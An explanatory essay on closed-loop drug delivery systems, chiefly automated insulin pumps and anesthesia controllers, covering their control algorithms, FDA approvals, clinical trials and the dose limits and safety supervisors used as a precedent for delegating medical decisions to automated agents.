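# Closed-loop drug delivery as a precedent for delegated medical autonomy

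## What a closed loop is and which decisions it takes over

A closed-loop drug delivery system measures a quantity in a patient's body, calculates a dose from that measurement and delivers the dose without waiting for approval. The drug changes the quantity, the system measures it again and the cycle repeats. People with diabetes wear such systems to control their insulin, and clinicians have used or tested them for anesthetics, sedatives, fluids and the drugs that raise blood pressure. These systems already make medical decisions that people have handed to them, so they are a possible model for handing decisions to AI agents.

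Cruise control works on the same principle, by measuring a car's speed and adjusting the engine to hold it. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a review of automated breathing machines, uses that comparison and distinguishes loops that regulate only the machine from physiological loops, which regulate something in the patient, such as blood oxygen. Many medical machines contain the first kind. A ventilator, for example, holds the oxygen fraction of its gas at the value a clinician has set, and the clinician still decides what the patient needs. With a physiological loop, the machine works out its own setting.

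The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a machine with such a loop a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. Its 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, defines this as a medical device that "automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable(s)" by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor that measures the patient. The definition covers ventilators and body-temperature systems as well as drug pumps.

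### One turn of the insulin loop

Insulin lets cells take up glucose from the blood, and in type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or none of it. Too little insulin over the years raises the risk of blindness, kidney failure and cardiovascular disease, while too much pushes glucose dangerously low (hypoglycemia). Treatment imitates a healthy pancreas with a continuous background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and high glucose readings. One common measure of success is time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). *Tandem Gets FDA Clearance for Insulin Pump System With Novel Automated Dosing* (Caffrey, 2019) described this measure as gaining acceptance as a predictor of complications.

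FDA's *What is the pancreas?* divides an automated insulin delivery system into four parts. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sits under the skin and estimates glucose every few minutes. A controller, which is software on the pump, a phone or another computer, turns the estimates into dose commands. A pump delivers the insulin. The fourth part is the patient, whose glucose changes with food, activity and how the body handles insulin. Engineers call these outside influences disturbances, and the loop is meant to correct for them.

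Suppose a person's glucose reads 190 mg/dL, up 3 since the last reading, and the controller's target is 120. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which follows blood glucose but can differ from it, and a transmitter sends the reading on. In Medtronic's SmartGuard system, according to a device summary republished by Innolitics, the pump receives the reading over Bluetooth and passes it, with anything the user has entered, to an algorithm in the pump's firmware. The algorithm compares the reading with the target. A typical controller also allows for the upward trend and for insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not yet acted. The algorithm then returns a command, such as a slightly higher basal rate, and the pump delivers a small amount of insulin under the skin. Five minutes later a new reading arrives and the calculation starts again. The system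 makes 288 dosing decisions a day this way, and the wearer doesn't notice most of them.

Automation takes over a person's role in a loop that already existed. A person who tests a drop of blood, works out a dose and injects it closes the loop by hand. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* describes ordinary surgery as a loop in which a monitor does the sensing and the anesthetist is both the controller and the part that delivers the drug. One weakness of human control is that people act irregularly and leave gaps between adjustments, as *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* notes.

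### Systems that resemble a closed loop

An insulin pump on a fixed program can deliver insulin for hours with nobody touching it, but it only carries out decisions that people made beforehand. Engineers call this open-loop control. In Paris in 1974, Slama and colleagues gave seven people with type 1 diabetes an intravenous insulin pump to carry in a shoulder bag for one to five days. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* recounts that the pump ran at preset basal rates and at rates 15 times higher for meals. It would have delivered the same insulin whether the patient's glucose was 60 or 260 mg/dL.

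A dose calculator has the opposite shortcoming. It uses the patient's current data, but a human has to confirm the result before any drug flows. One product can combine a dose calculator with a closed loop. DBLG2, an insulin controller that runs as an Android app, adjusts or suspends basal insulin every five minutes by itself and can deliver correction boluses, according to Innolitics. When the user enters the carbohydrates in a meal, however, the app recommends a bolus, which the user must confirm. Calling DBLG2 a closed loop therefore doesn't specify how much of its dosing is automatic.

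Target-controlled infusion is the hardest to tell apart from a closed loop, because it has a computer, a pump and a target. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* estimates that anesthesiologists use it for millions of patients a year. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* (Billard, 2015) explains how it works. The anesthesiologist chooses a drug concentration in the blood or at the site of effect in the brain. The software uses a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body and leaves it, adjusted for characteristics such as weight, height, age and sex, to calculate the infusion that should reach the target as fast as possible without overshooting. It updates the rate every 1 to 10 seconds.

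The only feedback the software receives is the amount of drug the pump has delivered, which it can use to calculate a catch-up bolus if the line blocks. It receives no measurements of the patient during the infusion, so two people with the same body measurements get the same infusion at the same target, even if one is deeply unconscious and the other is about to wake. The anesthesiologist has to notice the difference and adjust the target. Billard lists the method's reliance on typical population values as a standing criticism, since any patient may differ from the typical one.

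### How controllers turn readings into doses

The simplest controller switches two pumps on and off. In the early 1960s Arnold Kadish built what is widely credited as the first automated insulin system, with one pump for insulin and another for glucose or glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. The insulin pump ran when glucose rose above an upper limit, the other pump ran when it fell below a lower limit, and both stayed off in between. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) describes the machine and the three families of algorithm that have replaced on-off control in current insulin systems.

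Proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, comes from industry. It adds up three terms:

dose rate = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change

The error is the gap between measured and target glucose, 70 mg/dL in the example above. The accumulated error is the area between the measured and target curves over time, which grows if even a modest gap persists. The rate of change in the example is 3 mg/dL in five minutes, or 0.6 mg/dL per minute. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set how strongly the controller responds to each of these. A PID controller is easy to build because it needs no model of the body. Billard writes that in anesthesia it may swing back and forth around the target, respond late to abrupt changes and become erratic when interference wipes out the measurement.

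Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient. At each reading, the controller predicts where glucose will go under various possible doses, picks the sequence of doses that should keep it closest to the target, delivers only the first step and recalculates at the next reading. DBLG2 predicts glucose up to five hours ahead. Some anesthesia controllers use the gap between the measured and expected effect to correct the model rather than to change the infusion directly, so the model gradually fits the individual patient. Billard judges this approach probably safer than PID, because a controller that has already adapted can keep working tolerably well if the signal is lost. The obvious danger is that the model may fit the patient badly.

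Rule-based controllers follow a table of instructions drawn from clinical guidelines or expert practice. Fuzzy logic is a variant that imitates an experienced clinician's reasoning by using graded categories. A glucose of 190 may count as partly "high" and partly "acceptable", and the controller combines the rules for both to set the dose. Rules are easy to read, but evidence from clinicians using them does not always apply when a machine follows them. FDA gives the example of a decision table that clinicians tested with hourly adjustments and that a device then applies far more often, which changes the treatment even though the rules are the same.

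### Why delay makes control hard

According to Templer, rapid-acting insulin under the skin takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working, 40 to 60 minutes to reach its maximum effect and as long as 4 to 6 hours to wear off. A controller on a five-minute cycle issues another 8 to 12 commands before a given dose reaches its maximum effect, and 48 to 72 before it wears off. If the controller treated each high reading as new, it would add more insulin before the earlier doses had time to act, and the person would become hypoglycemic an hour or two later. An insulin-only system also cannot take a dose back. It can stop the pump, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. That is one argument for adding glucagon, which starts to act in about five minutes.

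The problem is most obvious at meals. Food can raise glucose before insulin given in response has had much effect, so a controller that waits for the rise acts too late. Templer reports that in fully automated systems, glucose typically climbs after a meal and then often falls too low as the late insulin takes effect. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* gives the delay in insulin action as the reason users should still announce meals and give the bolus themselves.

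Propofol, a common drug for inducing and maintaining unconsciousness, goes straight into a vein. According to Billard, intravenous anesthetics take effect within a few minutes and wear off within minutes or hours. A controller can therefore soon detect whether its last adjustment was right, though it still has to allow for some lag. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a system that adjusts propofol to a target of 50 on the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity. Its algorithm corrects for two delays: the time the monitor needs to sense and average the signal, and the time between a change in the infusion and the drug's peak effect.

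However, anesthetics can lower blood pressure and depress breathing, and because they act within minutes, an overdose leaves little time to respond. Fast action also doesn't help a controller prepare for what comes next. *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* objects that a loop can hold a steady level of sedation but cannot adjust the drug in advance for a later stage of the operation. An anesthesiologist may know that the surgeon is about to cut, just as a person with diabetes may know that dinner is in ten minutes, but no sensor can yet supply that information.

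### The early machines

Around 1950, Albert Faulconer and Reginald Bickford of the Mayo Clinic built a machine that controlled anesthesia using the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. That activity falls as anesthesia deepens. *The Quest for Anesthetic Depth* (Spittler, Bacon and Perkins, 2002) describes how the machine worked. A circuit summed the voltage from a single pair of scalp electrodes and converted it into pulses, which triggered a syringe pump that gave a small, fixed dose. The more active the brain, the more often the pump gave a dose. A human set the depth of anesthesia by adjusting the amplification.

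The machine kept animals anesthetized for two to three days without human interference, and in 1950 its builders reported on 50 patients undergoing major abdominal surgery. It never caught on. Spittler and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suggest two causes: the machine needed constant supervision and adjustment, and new muscle relaxants kept patients still without such deep anesthesia. Its builders had warned that automatic control could be no more reliable than the EEG information it relied on.

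The Biostator, on sale from 1977, automated glucose control, as the Mayo machine had attempted to automate anesthesia. It drew blood continuously from one arm, analyzed it and infused insulin or glucose into the other. Because it both measured glucose and delivered insulin in the bloodstream, it avoided much of the delay in modern systems. It was also bulky and intricate, and apart from hospital stays of 24 to 36 hours to help find a patient's ideal insulin dose, it served mainly as a research tool. Sampling blood and infusing through the veins carried unacceptable risks for a portable device, as *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* explains, so developers moved both the sensor and the insulin delivery to the tissue under the skin, which made the system wearable but the insulin slower to act.

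### Delegated authority

Two closed-loop devices can differ greatly in what they may do to a patient. Delegated authority means the dosing decisions that a system may carry out without human approval, along with the limits and conditions on those decisions. Its definition also includes who supervises the system and who can revoke the authority.

According to Innolitics, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller can raise, lower or suspend basal insulin, and it can give a correction bolus when it predicts that glucose will pass a threshold. Choosing the target is a larger decision. FDA wants manufacturers to state whether the automation makes that choice too. This is reasonable, because a system that picks its own target has much more authority than a system that pursues one a clinician has set.

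Limits include the maximum rate of a drug and the total amount over time. Supervision varies with the setting. An anesthesiologist may stand beside the patient, while the person wearing an insulin pump usually supervises it and is asleep for a third of the day. A user may revoke the device's authority by switching automatic control off, but the device can also stop automatic control itself when it detects a fault. It then enters what FDA calls a fallback mode, and a human may have to take over at short notice.

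In the United States, FDA must authorize a device before it can be sold, and the route depends on the device's risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is full approval of a high-risk device. Medtronic's MiniMed 770G insulin system received it in August 2020, according to FDA's *MiniMed 770G System* notice. A De Novo request asks FDA to classify a new type of device, as it did in December 2019 when it placed Control-IQ in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A 510(k) clears a device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows this finding for Tandem's Control-IQ+ in April 2026.

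## Shared control in the MiniMed 670G and the systems that followed

On September 28, 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which Medtronic (2016) announced as the first hybrid closed loop approved anywhere in the world. A hybrid closed loop is an automated insulin delivery system in which the controller adjusts insulin by itself but the user still announces each meal or requests the insulin for it. Some researchers at first used the term only for systems that adjust just basal insulin and give no automatic boluses. The 670G fits both definitions, while later systems that give automatic correction boluses fit only the broader one, which is now the usual one.

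### What the 670G decided and what it left to the user

The 670G has two modes. In Manual Mode it works as an ordinary pump, with optional features that stop insulin when glucose is low or about to be. In Auto Mode the controller raises, lowers or stops basal insulin every five minutes to bring glucose toward 120 mg/dL. The user can temporarily raise the target to 150 mg/dL for exercise and similar events but cannot otherwise change it, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, which reproduces FDA's summary of the evidence.

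The user still had to estimate the carbohydrates in each meal, enter them and deliver the bolus. Auto Mode gave no meal boluses, so skipping this step risked a large rise in glucose after eating. If a blood glucose reading was above 150 mg/dL, the pump calculated whether a correction bolus was needed and, if so, recommended one, but the user chose whether to take it.

The user also had to keep the sensor accurate. The pump converted the sensor's electrical signal into a glucose value by comparing it with finger-prick tests, so the user had to calibrate the sensor at least every 12 hours, and the instructions recommended four times a day. Before Auto Mode could start, the pump needed a 48-hour warm-up in Manual Mode, and the user and a clinician had to agree on a carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams of carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin.

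Under the labeling, users were never to base a dose on the sensor's reading and had to prick a finger instead, yet the controller adjusted basal insulin from those same readings all day and night. Medtronic and FDA likely accepted this because each five-minute basal adjustment is small and the controller can revise it at the next reading, whereas a bolus commits the user to much more insulin at once.

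### The conditions of approval

FDA approved the 670G in 104 days, according to Innolitics. It gave the device priority review as a novel technology and did not convene an advisory panel. In its approval order, FDA (2016) restricted the device to prescription use by people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over. It required a warning against use in children under 7 and in anyone who needed less than 8 units of insulin a day, the minimum the system needed to operate safely. FDA also required a year-long study after approval and annual reports that included the number of devices sold, so that it could judge how often reported problems occurred.

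Other limits made the controller's authority depend partly on whether someone capable was there to check it. The labeling excluded people who would not do at least four finger-prick tests a day, people who would not stay in contact with a health professional, and people whose sight or hearing was too poor to notice the pump's alarms.

### The pivotal trial

The main evidence came from a trial that Medtronic funded at ten centers. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System* (Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues, 2016) reported the first results, and *Glucose Outcomes with the In-Home Use of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Garg, Weinzimer and colleagues, 2017) gave separate figures for the 30 adolescents and 94 adults. All the participants had used a pump for more than six months. They wore the 670G for two weeks with its automatic features off, then used it for about three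 months, starting with six more days in Manual Mode.

For safety, the trial required participants to have a companion under the same roof every night and to upload their pump data daily for the first 14 days of Auto Mode so that Medtronic could monitor them. Nearly all of them also spent six days in a hotel, where they exercised for at least four hours a day and ate whatever they liked, while staff checked their glucose with blood tests. Of the 124 people who entered the study period, 123 finished it. The one who left felt too restricted by the protocol and disliked being unable to lower mildly high glucose with frequent correction boluses.

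Time in range rose from 66.7% in the run-in to 72.2% in the study period, and time at or below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.9% to 3.3%. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the previous three months, fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. Adolescents started with less time in range than adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports a rise from 60% to 67% in adolescents and from 69% to 74% in adults. Adolescents also used the system less, a median of 75.8% of the time compared with 88.0% for adults, according to Garg and colleagues.

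Nobody had severe hypoglycemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin. The FDA announced that there had been no serious adverse events, but its summary lists four: appendicitis, an infected wrist joint, an intestinal infection and worsening rheumatoid arthritis. None of these seems to have been caused by the pump. The summary also lists 24 episodes of severe hyperglycemia, 17 of them in the study period. Six of those 17 came from problems with the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, and another five came from software or hardware faults that drained the pump's backup battery. Medtronic fixed the software before approval.

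### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The trial had no control group. It compared the same people before and after they started using Auto Mode, with no hypothesis test planned in advance. The investigators listed limitations, reproduced by Diabetes Research Connection, that include the short duration, the relatively healthy participants and the unequal lengths of the two periods. They also wrote that the change in HbA1c might have come from taking part in the study.

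The trial's own numbers make that quite plausible. By the standard conversion, an HbA1c of 7.4% corresponds to an average glucose of about 166 mg/dL, and 6.9% to about 151. But the sensors recorded an average of 150 mg/dL in the run-in and 151 in the study period. So participants' average glucose had probably dropped to its new level before Auto Mode was switched on, perhaps because they had new equipment, fresh training and researchers watching. Sensor averages and HbA1c don't match exactly, so this is only a strong hint.

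The evidence for the controller is stronger on swings in glucose. Average glucose was unchanged, but people spent less time both too low and too high, which is what a working controller should achieve. But we can't tell from the study's design how much they would have improved over three more months with the same pump and sensor and no automation.

A single-arm trial is more useful for finding out whether a system works at home at all and what goes wrong when it does not, as with the battery fault. It is less informative about rare harms. Participants used the system for 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 years in total, with no severe hypoglycemia. By the usual rule of thumb for zero counts, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 episodes a year per 100 users. The trial had also excluded people with two or more severe episodes in the previous six months, who were the most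 likely to have another. Given these limits, FDA's demand for a longer study after approval makes sense.

### How the controller's authority widened

The most important change after the 670G was that controllers began to give correction boluses themselves. The 670G could already calculate a correction, but a human had to accept it. In the MiniMed 780G, Medtronic's successor to the 670G, and in Tandem's Control-IQ, the controller calculates and delivers the dose.

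The 780G's controller could give a correction bolus from the sensor's reading alone, whereas 670G users had to confirm the reading with a finger prick before taking one. Medtronic didn't need a new sensor for this change. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the 780G lists two compatible sensors, and one of them is the Guardian Sensor (3) from the 670G.

The 780G also let users choose a lower target. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* describes the system's pivotal trial, in which 157 adolescents and adults spent about 45 days each at targets of 100 and 120 mg/dL. Time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, while time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.3% to 2.3%. The system stayed in closed loop 94.9% of the time. This trial also had a single arm and a two-week run-in, so the same doubts apply. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports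 a more informative direct comparison of the two Medtronic systems in adolescents and young adults. They spent more time in range with the 780G and about as much time in hypoglycemia, and they received fewer alerts.

When glucose is high, the controller in Insulet's Omnipod 5 increases the small doses it already delivers every five minutes, rather than giving separate automatic correction boluses. The user can also request a correction bolus.

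| System | Who sets the target | Who gives corrections | Who handles meals | Who sets the starting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Manufacturer: 120 mg/dL, with a temporary 150 for exercise | Controller adjusts basal insulin; user accepts or declines correction boluses | User enters carbohydrates and delivers the bolus | User and clinician set the carbohydrate ratio; controller estimates basal needs from earlier insulin use |
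| MiniMed 780G | User, from the manufacturer's options | Controller adjusts basal insulin and gives correction boluses | User enters carbohydrates and delivers the bolus | User and clinician set the carbohydrate ratio; controller estimates basal needs from earlier insulin use |
| Control-IQ | Manufacturer, with separate sleep and exercise settings for the user to switch on | Controller adjusts basal insulin and gives correction boluses | User enters carbohydrates and delivers the bolus | User and clinician enter basal rates, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor, weight and total daily insulin |
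| Omnipod 5 | User, from the manufacturer's options | Controller adjusts its five-minute doses; user requests any correction bolus | User enters carbohydrates and delivers the bolus | User and clinician enter basal rates and bolus settings; controller then adapts its own dosing |

A system can take over one decision and return another to people, so these systems can't be ranked simply by how much authority they have. Control-IQ gives correction boluses that Omnipod 5 leaves to the user, but it relies more heavily on settings that a clinician has entered. The 780G does more on its own than the 670G but also gives the user more control over the target.

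The meal column is the same for every system in the table, and newer systems such as the iLet and Omnipod 6 are designed to change that. Updates to the established products have been more modest. The FDA approved an update to the 780G in April 2025, and Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System* records a further approval that December. Tandem now sells its controller as Control-IQ+, and users of both products still enter their meals.

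### The randomized trial of Control-IQ

Three years after FDA approved the 670G, diabetes researchers were still calling for randomized trials of closed-loop systems in commercial use. The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in October 2019, was a randomized test of Control-IQ. Seven US university centers enrolled 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71. They randomly assigned 112 to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor-augmented pump, which is a pump and glucose sensor without the closed loop. All 168 completed the 26-week trial.

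Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9 to 14), or about 2.6 more hours a day in range. Compared with the control group, the Control-IQ group spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL and ended with HbA1c 0.33 percentage points lower. No one in either group had a serious hypoglycemic event, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

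The control group helps explain the earlier puzzle about HbA1c. In both groups, HbA1c fell from 7.6% at screening to 7.4% at the start of the trial proper, before anyone had used the closed loop. The control group then stayed at 7.4% for six months, while the Control-IQ group continued to improve. In a before-and-after trial measured from screening, both drops would have looked like effects of the controller.

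The benefit was largest while people slept. Time in range was 70% with Control-IQ and 59% without it during the day, and 76% and 59% between midnight and 6 a.m. At 5 a.m. the median was 89% with Control-IQ and 62% without it. This is partly because the algorithm aims for a lower glucose level in the second half of the night. Automated control is also well suited to the night because nobody is eating, which means less of the information it needs is known only to the user, and because the user is not awake to make adjustments.

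Some caution is still warranted because participants knew which treatment they had and the Control-IQ group had more contact with staff. That group made 68 unscheduled visits, mostly to collect supplies or deal with device problems, against 13 in a control group half its size. In March 2019 the researchers suspended Control-IQ as a precaution after finding a software error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or give a mistaken bolus when delivery restarted. The suspension affected 33 people for up to four weeks. The researchers kept that period in the analysis, which would, if anything, make the closed loop look less effective.

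The trial also compared whole treatments, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from automatic correction boluses and how much from better control of basal insulin. Nor does it prove that Control-IQ is better than the 670G. The 11-point gain is about twice the 670G's before-and-after gain, but the participants and comparisons were different. The trial supports wider use of the controller, and later trials extended the evidence to younger patients. *Closed-loop systems* lists a 13-week randomized trial in 102 children aged two to six, in which Control-IQ increased time in range by 12.4 points relative to the comparison group.

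### The name "artificial pancreas"

The argument over what to call these devices dates from 2013, when Medtronic's MiniMed 530G entered the US market in a category that FDA called artificial pancreas device systems. Critics objected that the 530G could only withhold insulin. The pump stopped for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a preset low threshold, but it could not give extra insulin for high glucose, which is much of what a pancreas does.

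FDA could defend the name, because a pump that stops by itself when the sensor reads low is strictly a closed loop. The category's full name also included the qualifier "threshold suspend", and FDA (2018) was still using it for another pump five years later. But few patients would see the qualifier, and the words they would see, "artificial pancreas", suggest a replacement organ.

The 670G was a harder case because it could increase insulin as well as stop it. In its news release, the FDA noted that people often called the device an artificial pancreas and described it as adjusting insulin "with little or no input from the user", but added in the same paragraph that users must request insulin for meals. Medtronic was more careful. It also promised "minimal input", but it used the term "hybrid closed loop" and listed the carbohydrate entries, correction boluses and calibrations that patients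 still had to manage.

A reasonable test of a label is whether someone who believed it would stop doing a task that the device has not taken over. By this test, "artificial pancreas" overstates what has been delegated to both devices. A 530G user who believed it might leave high glucose untreated, and a 670G user might eat lunch without a bolus. "Little or no input" was a fair description of the 670G overnight but a poor one at mealtimes. Training and a prescription reduce the danger of an inaccurate name, since few people learn to use a pump from its name alone.

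FDA eventually changed the wording of its codes from "artificial pancreas device system" to "automated insulin dosing", as Innolitics shows in its copy of the agency's records. The new name describes a function instead of comparing the device to an organ. It still covers both pumps that can only stop insulin and pumps that give correction boluses on their own, so patients can't tell from the name which doses they still have to give themselves.

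## How the controller's doses are limited

When a controller gives correction boluses by itself, no one checks the dose first, so a miscalculation gives the patient the wrong amount of insulin. Manufacturers therefore limit how much insulin the controller may give and how often. Some of these limits are fixed numbers, while others depend on a forecast of the patient's glucose, which may be wrong.

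### Why too much insulin is the greater danger

Too much insulin can kill a person in hours, while too little usually takes days to do so, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes an insulin system the team built and tested with seven people. An overdose can cause severe hypoglycemia, leading to seizures and unconsciousness, and an unconscious person cannot eat sugar or call for help. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. By contrast, a few hours of high glucose after a meal are common.

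Designers therefore tolerate high glucose more than low glucose. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) uses formal methods to choose a PID controller's constants. Its design allows some temporary high glucose after meals but makes avoiding hypoglycemia a safety requirement.

A controller that gave no insulin whenever the right dose was uncertain would also be dangerous. Pumps normally contain only rapid-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting supply to fall back on. If the tubing kinks or the pump stays suspended, the last dose wears off and ketoacidosis can develop within hours. The MiniMed 630G stops insulin for two hours when the sensor reading falls to a set limit, and FDA's summary of its labeling warns that the pump may then suspend again and leave the user with limited insulin.

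### Insulin on board

To avoid giving the same correction twice, a controller estimates insulin on board. The simplest formula assumes that each dose wears off in a straight line:

insulin on board = sum over past doses of: dose × (1 − age of dose ÷ T)

T is the time insulin takes to wear off, and any dose older than T counts as zero. Real insulin starts slowly, peaks and then tails off, so many controllers use a curve instead. The controller subtracts the result from the correction it would otherwise give:

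correction = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces.

Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. Lowering glucose by 100 mg/dL takes 2 units. If the pump gave 2 units an hour ago and T is four hours, 1.5 units are still on board, so the controller gives only 0.5. If the pump gave 3 units an hour ago, 2.25 are still on board, so the controller gives no correction. If the controller ignored the earlier dose in the first case, it would give another 2 units, leaving 3.5 units still to act. Without food to offset it, that would be enough insulin to lower glucose to 45 mg/dL.

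The calculation depends on accurate settings. Suppose insulin lasts six hours in this person but the controller is set for four. Three hours after a 2-unit dose, it calculates that 0.5 units remain when the true amount is 1 unit. The next correction is then half a unit too large, which lowers glucose by an extra 25 mg/dL.

The controller also counts only insulin delivered by the pump. According to the FDA, the MiniMed 780G carries a boxed warning that its active insulin total leaves out injections by syringe or pen. Someone who injects insulin and then turns on automatic control too soon may get too much insulin.

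### Limits in commercial systems

The most direct limits are caps on the basal rate and on any single correction. Tandem's Control-IQ gives only 60% of the correction it calculates, up to 6 units, and makes at most one automatic correction an hour. In the example above, the 0.5 units would become 0.3. After an hour, some of a dose's effect has appeared but most is still to come, so the controller also has to allow for insulin on board. Medtronic's 780G can give a correction as often as every five minutes, so it can respond sooner but depends more on a good estimate of insulin on board.

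The range of available targets also limits doses, because users cannot set a glucose target lower than the manufacturer has designed for. Control-IQ+ aims for 112.5 to 160 mg/dL in normal use, 112.5 to 120 during sleep and 140 to 160 during exercise, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026).

Some limits concern who may use the controller. Control-IQ+ is for people who weigh at least 20 pounds and take at least 5 units of insulin a day. FDA gives a range of 8 to 250 units a day for automatic control in the MiniMed 770G. The lower limits make sense because a given error matters more in a small person. An error of half a unit is a tenth of the daily total for someone who needs 5 units, but only a hundredth for someone who needs 50.

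Manufacturers also limit how long a controller may stay at its minimum or maximum delivery. If several hours of maximum insulin haven't brought glucose down, the sensor may be wrong or the insulin may not be reaching the body. After a set time at either extreme, the 780G switches to a steady "safe basal" rate, calculated for that patient, for up to 90 minutes. If the problem clears, automatic adjustment resumes. Otherwise, the pump returns to Manual Mode. The system also sounds mandatory alarms when glucose is at 64 mg/dL and when it has been at or above 250 mg/dL for three hours.

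These interruptions protect users from a failing controller, but they also end automatic control when it may still be helping. According to Innolitics (2025), an updated version of Insulet's Omnipod 5 that FDA cleared in December 2025 lets users stay in automatic mode after they acknowledge an alert about restricted delivery.

Another common limit is to suspend insulin when the system predicts low glucose. Innolitics describes Medtronic's stand-alone algorithm for this, which stops insulin for at least 30 minutes, then restarts it when glucose recovers or after two hours at most. The user can restart it at any time. The 30-minute minimum prevents the pump from switching on and off with every small change in the reading, and the two-hour maximum reduces the risk of ketoacidosis.

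Limits on learning restrict how fast a controller changes its own settings over days or weeks. A controller that adapts too quickly might treat a day of illness or a failing sensor as a lasting change in the person's need for insulin. Its own doses also affect the glucose readings it learns from, so an early error can distort what it learns next. Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that adapted weekly in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*, while the 780G adapts daily. A designer can also cap the size of each change. With a cap of 10% a week, a setting would need five weeks to rise by half, which gives the user or clinician time to notice a mistake.

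### Constraints inside the controller and supervisors outside it

A designer can put a limit inside the controller's own calculation or in separate software that checks the result. Model predictive control suits the first approach. A simplified version chooses the doses that minimize

(predicted glucose outside the target zone)² + a × (insulin above basal)² + b × (insulin below basal)²

added up over the forecast period, with every dose between zero and a maximum. If *a* is larger than *b*, the controller is slow to add insulin and quick to cut it. Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle (2016) use unequal costs of this kind in *Periodic zone-MPC with asymmetric costs for outpatient-ready safety of an artificial pancreas*.

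The advantage is that the controller accounts for the limit when it plans. If it can't give more than 2 units in the next hour, it can start dosing earlier. But unlike a cap on the dose itself, a limit on predicted glucose is only as reliable as the prediction. If the model underestimates a person's sensitivity to insulin, the controller may satisfy every constraint in its calculations and still cause hypoglycemia.

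An independent supervisor can reduce or reject the controller's command, as in GlucOS. At each new reading, a neural network and a simple PID controller separately calculate a basal rate for the next 30 minutes. The supervisor adds up how much more insulin the network has specified than the PID controller over the previous three hours. The pump uses the network's rate unless this difference exceeds the limit, in which case the supervisor reduces the dose to stay within it.

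Venugopalan and colleagues set the limit at three hours' worth of basal (background) insulin. They reason that all correct algorithms deliver about the same amount of insulin in the long run and differ mainly in timing. A network that predicts a meal may therefore deliver the next three hours' basal insulin early. If the meal never comes, the pump can withhold basal insulin while the body's own glucose production uses up the excess.

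This limits the size of an overdose but doesn't prevent one. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the network could deliver 3 extra units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, those 3 units could lower it by 150 mg/dL, and the body replaces that glucose only gradually. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction might cause low glucose even with the limit in place.

A separate supervisor is useful because it can be much simpler than the controller it checks, which makes it easier to prove correct. The formally verified dose calculation in GlucOS takes 25 lines of code, while the corresponding function in OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192 lines and 63 inputs and settings. Nobody has to understand how the network reached its answer, and the supervisor keeps working when the user installs a new network.

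The supervisor in GlucOS relies on the same glucose sensor as the network, so a wrong reading can cause errors in both. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor and pump hardware are sound. They also add a check that compares the person's expected glucose behavior with what actually happens, and a large mismatch suggests that something has gone badly wrong.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) proposes a controller that learns dosing by trial and error, but each dose must pass a conformal safety check. Conformal methods use past forecasting errors to put a margin around a new forecast, wide enough to contain the true value a chosen percentage of the time, such as 95%. The check can reject a dose if glucose might fall too low anywhere within the margin. The margin is reliable only while new errors resemble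 past ones.

### Barrier functions and formal guarantees

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach a boundary. Let *h* be the distance between glucose and a lower limit of 70 mg/dL. The rule is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.02 per minute, glucose may fall by up to 0.4 mg/dL a minute when it is at 90, but by only 0.1 when it is at 75. A safety layer compares each dose from the main controller with this rule and, if the dose would break it, substitutes the closest dose that would not.

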